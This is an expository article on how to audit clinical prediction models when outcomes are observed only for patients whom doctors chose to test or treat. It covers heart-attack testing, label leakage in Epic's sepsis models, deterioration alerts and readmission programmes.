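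The researchers counted diagnoses of blockage or heart damage, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths within 30 days. Apart from deaths, they could see only events that brought a patient back to the same health system, so the true rates may be higher. They compared the rates with 2%, the 30-day risk at which guidelines recommend considering a test. Among all eligible untested patients, the rate was 1.1%. It was 15.6% in the top tenth of predicted risk and 6.8% in the next tenth. The cut-offs for these tenths came from the tested patients, who were at higher risk, so the top two tenths together included only 0.9% of the untested patients.

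Some of the deaths may have been unrelated to the heart, since a model that predicts blockages will also tend to pick out people who are ill in other ways. But even without counting deaths, 4.9% of untested patients in the highest-risk quarter had a confirmed blockage or a dangerous heart rhythm, more than twice the guideline level.

A doctor might also recognise the danger but decide against testing because the patient is too frail for an invasive procedure. The researchers had already excluded people aged 80 or over, people with a poor prognosis, and untested patients with a diagnosis or troponin result that pointed to heart damage. They then looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, which doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of a heart problem, however frail. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% of these patients had an event, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients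 at that level of risk. The lower rate shows that the doctors did have useful information the model lacked, but they also appear to have overlooked some patients in danger.

These results support the model's ranking of untested patients, but not its predicted probabilities. A 30-day event and a positive test are different outcomes, and converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often an untreated blockage causes an event.

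### Staff who test more and staff who test less

A high event rate shows that patients were at risk, but they might have fared just as badly with a test. To find out whether testing would have helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between the teams of nurses who first assess patients on arrival. Patients seen by some teams were later tested more often than patients seen by others, and patients do not choose which team is on duty. The data included 3,951 shifts, averaging about 62 patients each. For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among everyone else on the shift, then compared later outcomes, adjusting for predicted risk, hour, day and season.

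Across 123,289 first visits, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better on average. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year (2.6 percentage points) than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In one example from the paper, doctors tested 19.9% of high-risk patients arriving on a Monday evening during the highest-testing tenth of shifts and 16.8% during the lowest. Three extra tests per 100 patients can hardly prevent 2.6 deaths. Another model, which sorts the shifts into quarters, puts the range for high-risk patients at 5.8% to 32.3%. Even with this much wider gap, every ten extra tests would have to prevent one death, which is a remarkably large benefit. The estimate is also imprecise, with a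 standard error nearly half its size. High-testing teams may also have been better at other parts of emergency care, although the researchers point out that this should have helped low-risk patients as well.

These comparisons also require that staff who test more do so for all sorts of patients. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) uses an invented court to show what can go wrong otherwise. One judge finds 59% of defendants liable, the most of any judge, but wrongly holds only 5% of the careful ones liable. The judge who finds the fewest liable, 51%, wrongly holds 45% of the careful ones liable. A researcher who assumed the first judge was simply stricter would draw false conclusions about how being found liable affects people. In the hospital data, high-testing shifts tested more patients at every level of predicted risk, including 3.0% of the lowest-risk patients compared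 with 0.4% on low-testing shifts. That is reassuring, though the pattern might not hold for patients who differ in unrecorded ways.

The shifts provide no evidence about patients whom even the highest-testing staff would have sent home untested. In their most cautious estimate of the missing testing, the researchers raised the testing rate only for the highest-risk fifth of patients, to match the highest-testing quarter of shifts. That would add tests equal to 15.6% of the current number. In a looser estimate, they assumed that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same score, and the increase was 99.5%.

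Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the simpler analyses on 4,425,247 emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. They again found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. The insurance claims contained no ECGs, laboratory results or shift times, so the researchers could not repeat the checks that make the hospital study persuasive.

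### Contraction

Auditors can also use differences between doctors to compare a model with the doctors directly. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method for this, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The auditor starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge and removes those the model rates as most risky, as if they had been jailed, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge. The auditor then compares the share of the remaining defendants who failed to return with the share among those the stricter judge released.

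In a hospital, the doctor who orders the most tests takes the place of the lenient judge, because she has the most patients with known results. The steps are:

1. Find doctors whose patients are comparable, ideally because the rota assigns patients more or less at random.
2. Take the doctor who tests most and rank her tested patients by the model's score.
3. Remove the lowest-scored tests until her testing rate matches that of a doctor who tests less.
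4. Count the positives among the tests that remain and compare them with the positives that the second doctor found.

Suppose doctor A tests 30 of her 100 patients and finds 6 blockages, while doctor B tests 15 of his 100 and finds 3. If the model removes the 15 of A's tests that it scored lowest, her remaining 15 tests still find 5 blockages, 2 more than B found with the same number of tests. Removing 15 of A's tests at random would have left 3 blockages on average, so the model's ranking accounts for the difference.

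The example contains two comparisons that depend on different assumptions. The auditor needs only the results of A's patients to say that the model would have halved A's tests and missed one blockage. To say that the model does better than B, the auditor must also assume that A's and B's patients are alike. If A works nights and sees sicker people, some of the difference between 5 and 3 is due to the patients rather than the model.

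If the patients are alike, at least 6 in every 100 have a blockage, so B probably sent home at least 3 per 100 whose blockages A would have found.

The doctors must also differ enough in how often they test. If A tested 16 patients and B tested 15, the model could remove only one test, and the auditor would learn almost nothing about the model's ranking. The auditor would also need about 1,500 patients for each doctor to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5 and 3 positives per 100 at the usual significance level. Doctors in a real emergency department test far less often than in this example, so a real audit would need many more patients.

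Contraction can only remove tests. Doctor A left 70 patients untested, and nobody knows which of them had a blockage. If the model selected 40 patients in 100 for testing, at least 10 of them would have no result. Even at 15 tests, the method is used to evaluate a joint procedure in which A chooses first and the model then removes patients from her list. A model working alone might pick some of the 70, and we couldn't tell from the data whether it was right. Contraction is therefore suited to the over-testing that Mullainathan and Obermeyer found, but it can't be used to evaluate a model whose main benefit would be finding the heart attacks that every doctor misses.

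Later work has tried to make the comparison more rigorous. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and describes other methods that use variation between decision-makers to calculate a range for a model's accuracy instead of a single figure. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies and improves on current heuristics and estimates the main performance measures efficiently. The method's demonstration, like the original bail example, comes from criminal justice.

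### Filling in the missing results

The easiest way to deal with untested patients is to record them all as negative. Developers have often done so, particularly for conditions such as sepsis whose definition includes a laboratory test. This does the most harm when doctors test one group of patients less readily than another, a problem researchers call disparate censorship. Patients in the less-tested group then appear healthier than they are, and a model trained on the records will recommend fewer tests for them.

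*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) compared testing rates for Black and White patients in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of US hospital records. The rates differed for every common test the study examined except troponin and D-dimer, a blood test for clots. "Untested" is therefore unlikely to mean the same thing for both groups. The differences alone do not prove bias, because the groups may have arrived with different illnesses.

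A more selective rule is to fill in a negative result only when doctors agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding labels when experts consistently make the same decision, if there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. This would be sensible for patients with a sprained ankle, but in the heart attack data it could label as healthy the patients whose risk doctors routinely overlook.

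Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, estimate the missing results instead. Their method, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), first trains a risk model on tested patients and a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested. It then repeatedly gives untested patients their current predicted risk as a provisional label, keeps the real results for tested patients, and refits the risk model to these labels. A penalty during refitting lowers the estimates for untested patients, more strongly for those who were more likely to be tested.

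For an untested patient with a provisional risk of 30%, a single round of the penalty, considered alone, would lower the estimate to about 24% if the patient had had a 90% chance of being tested, but only to about 29% if the chance had been 10%. This offsets the advantage that groups doctors test often have in the records. The reduction does not come from new evidence about the patient, and the penalty disappears if the method uses the actual testing decision instead of the estimated chance of a test.

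DCEM assumes that testing depends only on recorded features, including the patient's group, and that group membership affects testing but not disease once the other features are known. In one set of simulations, one group had half the disease rate of the other but was twice as likely to be tested. DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as negative. A model trained only on tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but DCEM had a smaller difference in performance between the two groups and a much better worst case, 0.768 compared with 0.623.

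Chang and Wiens also used the records of 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis. About 90% had had the relevant blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. DCEM reached an AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every label. But the invented rules relied on recorded features, so the experiment could not show what happens when doctors act on other information, such as the ECG. Doctors in the heart attack study did act on the ECG, so DCEM's central assumption would have failed there.

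Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, a paper for the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference, allow for information that only the doctor has. They add an unrecorded quantity *Z* to the patient's risk score *r*, so that it influences both the disease and the decision to test:

*r* = *Xβ* + *Z*

P(*Y* = 1) = σ(*r*)

P(tested) = σ(*αr* + *Xδ*)

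The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights *β* describe how the recorded features affect risk, *α* describes how strongly testing follows risk, and *δ* represents reasons for testing that are unrelated to risk, such as an age limit in a screening policy. Many combinations of these values can fit the same records, so the researchers add two constraints from medical knowledge. The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of disease at a known figure. The expertise constraint sets some of the *δ* weights to zero, assuming that doctors are skilled enough that those features affect testing only through risk. A patient's height, for example, should not affect whether she has a cancer test except by changing her risk of cancer.

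In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint made the estimates more precise and nearly always more accurate. The researchers then applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The model estimated the risk for the other 49%, with overall prevalence fixed at 2%.

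The estimate for untested women depends heavily on that prevalence figure. The tested women's cancers amount to about 1.5% of the whole group, which leaves roughly 0.5% for the untested women and implies that about 1 in 100 of them had cancer. If the true prevalence were 1.6%, the result would be about 1 in 700, and if it were 2.5%, about 1 in 50. The method can treat prevalence as approximate, but its estimates for the untested then become less certain.

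Some of the untested women attended a visit after the ten years, so their predicted risk could be compared with later diagnoses. Cancer had been diagnosed in 4.1% of those in the highest-risk fifth and 1.6% of those in the lowest. The AUROC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established risk calculators. By contrast, the ECG models that Schubert and colleagues examined ranked untested patients worse than chance. Without the prevalence constraint, Balachandar and colleagues' model predicted that cancer risk falls as women approach 45, because the few younger women who have mammograms tend to be at unusually high risk.

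Cancer registries provide reasonable estimates of prevalence, but there is no comparable count of blockages among emergency department patients, since nearly all of them leave without a definitive test. The expertise constraint is also hard to apply here. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors gave chest pain too much weight, testing patients who had it 16 percentage points more often than others with the same predicted risk. An auditor who assumed that chest pain affected testing only through risk would wrongly treat the extra testing as evidence that these patients were at higher risk.

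Two papers from 2026 take opposite approaches to the missing labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses a second model to predict them, so that an auditor can compare groups across the whole population and not just among those who received a favourable decision. The comparison therefore depends on the second model's accuracy. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* argues that the assumptions behind statistical recovery are hard to justify when the doctor's prognosis determines which outcomes anyone sees. It keeps the usual accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the others, relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses bring back the disagreements between experts that outcome audits are supposed to avoid.

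### Testing some of the untested at random

A hospital could avoid most of these assumptions by testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors would have sent home. Random selection does not depend on how a patient looks or what the doctor suspects, so the sampled patients are, on average, like the rest, even in ways that nobody recorded.

In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, every doctor tests like doctor A. They test 3,000 patients and find 600 blockages. The hospital then tests a random 700 of the other 7,000 and finds 7 blockages. Since the sample is a tenth of the untested patients, the best estimate is that the doctors missed 70 blockages, which gives them a sensitivity of 600 out of 670, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 81% to 96%, because the sample contained only 7 blockages. The auditor can see this uncertainty and reduce it by testing more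 people, whereas a larger dataset would not correct a wrong prevalence figure or make up for a missing ECG.

The same 700 results would also show how a model would perform if it selected more patients for testing than any doctor does, which contraction can't show. The auditor gives each sampled patient a weight of ten, adds the patients whom doctors tested, and calculates sensitivity, calibration or AUROC for the whole population. The sampling rate can vary between patients, provided that everyone has some chance of selection. For example, a hospital could test one in five of the patients with high scores and one in 500 of those with low scores, and weight them by 5 and 500. This would concentrate the tests where the doctors and the model disagree, but a single positive among the low-scored patients would count as 500 and could change the result substantially.

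Catheterisation is hard to offer widely because it costs tens of thousands of dollars, exposes the patient to a large dose of radiation and can cause kidney failure, arterial damage or a stroke. Few ethics committees would approve it for people with no sign of heart trouble, and many of those people would refuse it, which would leave the auditor with selective labels again. Cheap, safe tests are much easier to offer widely, as they were in a Nigerian study of primary care.

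The ethics are different for high-risk untested patients, because their event rates already exceed the level at which guidelines recommend considering a test. A hospital could randomly assign some of their doctors to receive a prompt suggesting a test, and leave the decision to the doctors. Comparing deaths and heart attacks between patients whose doctors did and did not receive prompts would show whether the prompts helped, without relying on differences between shifts. It would not fully solve the labelling problem, since doctors would still turn down some prompts for unrecorded reasons. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe random testing of high-risk patients as ideal but beyond the scope of their paper, and use the shifts as a limited substitute.

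## Sepsis and deterioration alerts: did the model predict before the clinicians acted?

In the heart attack study, doctors' decisions determined which patients had a result, but with sepsis those decisions are part of the result itself. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's extreme response to an infection. No single test confirms it, so auditors usually identify cases afterwards from hospital records, partly by checking whether a doctor treated the patient for an infection.

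### How a record becomes a sepsis case

Researchers most often identify sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria, an international definition from 2016. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a culture, a test that tries to grow microbes from blood or another body fluid, and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics. The first dose had to fall between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The patient counted as having sepsis if their score on a standard scale of organ failure also rose by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

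Organ failure is a patient outcome, but doctors order the culture and the antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognises may get neither, and the records will then count her as free of sepsis, just as some developers count untested patients as negative. If a model flagged her, the audit would score the flag as a false alarm.

The choice of sepsis definition also changes the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, with 5,832 cases; 0.85 under a definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, with 3,881 cases; and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's rules for hospital quality reporting, with 2,366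 cases.

The criteria also set the official onset time of sepsis, which can be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and suggested when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians reading a case for a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than a doctor on a busy ward would, but if the figure is even roughly right, an alert four hours before "onset" could still come too late to prompt treatment.

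### Scoring well on the doctor's suspicion

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 40 of those 50 before the patients meet the sepsis criteria, and for 95 of the other 950. Software that only reported whether a doctor had ordered a culture would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. Those results would look respectable in a journal, but the software would give doctors no new information.

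Real models are less crude, but many include treatments and test orders among their inputs, which inflates their measured performance. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. The remedy is to check when each prediction was made.

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery. The software scores her from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score is 6 or higher.

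| Time | Event | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | She seems well | 2 |
| 09:30 | A nurse finds her confused, and the doctor suspects an infection | 4 |
| 10:00 | The doctor orders a blood culture and a lactate test | 4 |
| 10:20 | The software sends an alert | 8 |
| 10:45 | She receives her first antibiotic | 8 |
| 12:30 | A blood test shows failing kidneys, and she meets the sepsis criteria | 15 |
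| 18:00 | She is in intensive care | 45 |

An auditor who uses the patient's highest score from the whole stay, 45, will record a success. An auditor who counts only the scores up to 12:30 will also record a success, with more than two hours' warning. But the doctor had ordered tests 20 minutes before the alert. To find out whether the software gave the doctor new information, an auditor should count only the scores up to 10:00. The highest of those is 4, so this patient counts as a miss.

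Even this cut-off is an approximation. The doctor began to suspect sepsis at 09:30, but the record did not show it until 10:00, so an alert at 09:40 would have counted as a success even though it told the doctor nothing new. The rule can also be too strict. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, can rise for reasons other than sepsis. If the doctor had ordered only a lactate test, to check for something else, the alert at 10:20 might have been useful.

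### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a regression that used data from the patient's record, including antibiotics, to produce a score from 0 to 100.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which they described as the first independent check of Epic's model. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the university's medical centre, Michigan Medicine, and found sepsis in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documents and earlier studies involving the company had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine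 patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and the positive predictive value, the share of flagged hospitalisations with sepsis, was 12%. These figures imply that the model flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise about its onset and timing.

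The 2021 study counted predictions up to the onset of sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of also excluding predictions made after clinicians began to act. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis under either the CDC's criteria or Medicare's. They treated orders for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then took each patient's highest score before each of three cut-off times.

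| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. When the researchers removed predictions made after one kind of order at a time, the AUROC was lowest for blood cultures (0.53) and highest for fluids (0.61). Leakage would produce this pattern, because doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

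Leakage may not explain all of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47, though. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Reliance on orders can't explain that fall, so more than half of the Epic model's fall may simply reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier with less data.

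The researchers summarised each stay by its highest score, which may also have counted against the model. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86, so the model had more chances to give a high score to patients without sepsis. This probably lowered the 0.62 and may help explain why the last figure fell below 0.5. The model was still a poor early warning, since at the last cut-off it flagged only one in five sepsis cases and 19 of every 20 flags were wrong.

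### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022, more than a year before Kamran and colleagues published. It uses decision trees, is trained on Sepsis-3 cases and can be retrained on each hospital's own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

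Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. Before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, it alerted a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the site.

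That is a large improvement. However, Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't yet available, and excluding the affected patients removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. False alarms also remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

The hospitals were also using the alerts during the study. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason then meets the criteria for sepsis. The alert would look correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that sepsis rates did not change when the new version went live. This is only partly reassuring, because the sites had already used the old version's alerts, so their earlier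 rates may have contained the same distortion. The total can also stay stable while doctors change which patients they treat and when.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version without showing its scores to staff. They also repeated Kamran's check and concluded that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results only partly support that conclusion. Under Sepsis-3, removing predictions made after a culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but removing those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

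The definition probably explains much of this. Dutta and colleagues started the Sepsis-3 clock at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. In the invented timeline, sepsis would begin at 10:00 instead of 12:30. Their main analysis had already left out nearly everything after those two events, so removing it again could hardly change the result. A lactate order can come before the clock starts, so only the lactate check had much to remove. Wong and colleagues did the same check and found a fall of at most 0.02. It isn't clear why the two studies differ. The new version's inputs still include medication given to the patient, so some leakage remains possible.

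Accuracy also depends on which of a patient's scores the auditor uses, since a three-day stay produces nearly 300. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently in three hospitals around Boston, without local retraining. They first used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never had it, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then tested, at each hour of the stay, how well every patient's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

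The one-score method uses the date of diagnosis, which nobody on the ward knows in advance, to choose which score to judge. If a patient triggers alerts on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis on Friday, the method leaves out the early alerts. The hourly method counts them against the model, which is closer to what the nurse experiences. It is also a harder test because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Since 72% of the sepsis cases occurred in the first 12 hours, a model can do much better in other evaluations by giving higher scores to new arrivals.

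### Whether alerts save lives

A late alert might still help if it pushed a doctor who had already ordered tests to start antibiotics sooner. When the 2024 study appeared, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that several organisations had published on the model's positive impact on patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that showed a possible improvement in outcomes, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients did not get antibiotics any faster.

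The favourable study found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues doubt the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital campaigning against sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 severe cases and 20 deaths one year, then the same numbers the next year plus 50 mild cases in which nobody dies. Its death rate falls from 20% to 13%, although the number of deaths hasn't changed.

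A larger study from New Jersey avoided relying on a diagnosis by selecting patients by their risk score on another Epic product, the Deterioration Index. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the index combines 31 measures from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It predicts any of four events, which The Hospitalist lists as death, cardiopulmonary arrest, transfer to intensive care and a call to the rapid-response team, which comes when a ward patient is getting worse.

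Two of those events are decisions by clinicians. If an alert brings the rapid-response team, the visit counts as one of the events the index predicts, whether or not the patient was in danger. Once the alerts are live, measuring the index's accuracy against this outcome is therefore of little use, and an auditor has to compare deaths with and without the alerts.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the New Jersey health system alerted rapid-response staff by phone at 11 hospitals when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) score rose above 60. The study compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients before and after the alerts began. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and rapid-response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. RWJBarnabas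 Health (2026) announced that the alert system had contributed to fewer deaths.

The adjusted 18% reduction in odds would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, so roughly a quarter of the raw fall seems to reflect differences in the patients.

The rise in activations is also too small to easily explain the remaining fall in deaths. The team visited about 12 more patients in every 100. If those 12 had the average risk of death, fewer than three of them would have died without the visit, yet the adjusted fall is more than three deaths per 100. The alerts could still be responsible if the extra visits went to the sickest patients, or if the team came sooner to patients it would have visited anyway, but something else may also have improved.

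A before-and-after study can't separate these explanations. Comparing each hospital with itself removes lasting differences between hospitals, and applying the same threshold in both periods avoids the mistake of comparing flagged patients with everyone else. But better staffing, new treatments or a milder flu season in the later period would still look like an effect of the alerts.

Kaiser Permanente, a health system based in California, introduced its own deterioration alerts one group of hospitals at a time. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who triggered live alerts with patients whose scores would have triggered one at hospitals still waiting for the system. The second group served much like a hold-out group, though it was not randomly assigned. HealthDay reports 15,487 hospitalisations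 with live alerts and 28,462 without. Deaths within 30 days of the alert were 16% lower at the live hospitals after adjustment (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

Suppose mortality among high-risk patients falls from 20% to 16% at a hospital that switches on alerts, and from 20% to 17% over the same months at a hospital still waiting to do so. In a before-and-after study of the first hospital, the alerts would appear to have cut mortality by four percentage points. The staged comparison would reduce that estimate to one point, because the drop at the waiting hospital suggests that mortality would probably have fallen by three points without the alerts.

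| Rival explanation for fewer deaths | RWJBarnabas, before and after | Kaiser Permanente, staged roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients are sicker than other patients | Removed | Removed |
| Care was improving at every hospital | Not removed | Largely removed |
| A hospital made other changes when its alerts began | Not removed | Not removed |
| Staff took more measurements, so milder patients crossed the threshold | Not removed | Not removed |
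| More dying patients went home or to a hospice before death | Not removed | Largely removed, by counting deaths for 30 days |

A staged roll-out removes most of the effect of trends over time, but not all of it. More hospitals have live alerts in later months, so patients with live alerts tend to come from those months, and the analysis still has to adjust for the date. If the best-run hospitals volunteer to go first, their patients may also do better for reasons unrelated to the software. Randomising the order of the hospitals, or the alerts themselves, would deal with that.

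The New Jersey result is a reduction in deaths of about 14% when converted from odds to risk, close to Kaiser's 16%. This similarity makes the New Jersey result more believable, though the two systems used different models and counted deaths over different periods.

Other studies have found comparison groups within a single hospital. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, another deterioration alert. The study compared how outcomes changed on general medical wards, which received the alerts, and on specialist wards, which did not, over the same period. This accounts for hospital-wide trends, provided outcomes on both kinds of ward would have changed in the same way without the alerts.

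*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold at a Stanford hospital, which sent alerts when the Deterioration Index reached 65. Patients who peak at 64 are probably much like those who peak at 66, so the alert is the likely cause of any sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold. This design, called regression discontinuity, does not require a comparison with an earlier period or a second hospital. The study found no jump in patients' measured characteristics at the threshold and significantly fewer escalations in care among those above it. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about someone with a score of 90. Fewer escalations could mean that earlier treatment kept patients stable, but staff decide when to escalate,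 and those who had already assessed a patient after the alert may have felt less need to call for help.

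## Readmission predictions that trigger extra care

An auditor reviewing a sepsis alert has to find out whether the alert came before the doctor's own suspicion. A readmission score usually comes first, and staff respond to it with help that may keep the patient out of hospital. If the help works, the patient isn't readmitted and the score looks wrong. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this kind of prediction self-negating, in contrast to a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because people act on it.

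Kaiser Permanente Northern California began using a readmission score in January 2016. The score estimates a patient's risk of dying or having an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. It comes from a logistic regression that Kaiser developed on its patients from 2010 to 2013, with five inputs: how ill the patient was on arrival, long-term illnesses, length of stay, whether the patient is to have full resuscitation, and other admissions in the previous 30 days.

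Patients with a predicted risk of 25% or more on the day they leave the hospital enter the Transitions Program. Case managers then support them for 30 days, mostly by phone. Patients at 45% or more were supposed to get more intensive calls. Kaiser set both cut-offs according to how many staff it had. Patients below 25% receive usual care unless a clinician asks to include them in the program.

*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,539,285 discharges from Kaiser's 21 hospitals between June 2010 and December 2018. The hospitals joined the programme one after another, in a non-random order. As in the CHARTwatch study, the main analysis used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes in one group with the change in another. Here the groups were patients with a predicted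 risk of 25% or more and patients below that level. The researchers also compared patients just above each cut-off with patients just below it.

| Comparison | Readmission within 30 days | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All patients at 25% or above, before and after, relative to lower-risk patients | 2.5 points lower (95% CI 2.0 to 3.1) | No difference (odds ratio 1.00, 0.95 to 1.04) |
| Just above 25% and just below | 2.7 points lower (2.2 to 3.2) | 0.7 points lower (0.0 to 1.4) |
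| Just above 45% and just below | 1.2 points lower (2.6 lower to 0.1 higher) | 0.6 points lower (1.8 lower to 0.6 higher) |

The 2.5-point figure is probably too high. The study derives it from an odds ratio of 0.91 and a readmission rate of 26.9% before the programme, but cutting the odds by 9% from that level gives a rate of 25.1%, a fall of 1.8 points. The raw rate among patients above the cut-off barely changed, from 26.9% before the programme to 26.5% after. The estimated benefit therefore depends on the inference that readmissions would otherwise have risen. This is plausible, because Kaiser's patients were getting sicker and its overall readmission rate rose from 12.1% in 2010 to 13.3% in 2018.

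### When success looks like error

Marafino and colleagues also tracked the ratio of observed to expected events, using the score to calculate the expected number. After the roll-out the ratio fell significantly among patients above the cut-off but not among those below it. They treated this as evidence that the programme was working. An auditor who didn't know about the programme would report the same fall as evidence that the model over-predicts for high-risk patients.

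In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 patients whose risk of readmission without support is 30%, and the model predicts this correctly. Support cuts the risk to 20%, and the hospital offers it to anyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more. Each year the developers retrain the model on the latest outcomes.

| Year | Predicted risk | Support | Readmissions | Audit finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
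| 1 | 30% | Yes | 200 | Over-prediction by 10 points |
| 2 | 20% | No | 300 | Under-prediction by 10 points |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 200 | Over-prediction by 10 points |

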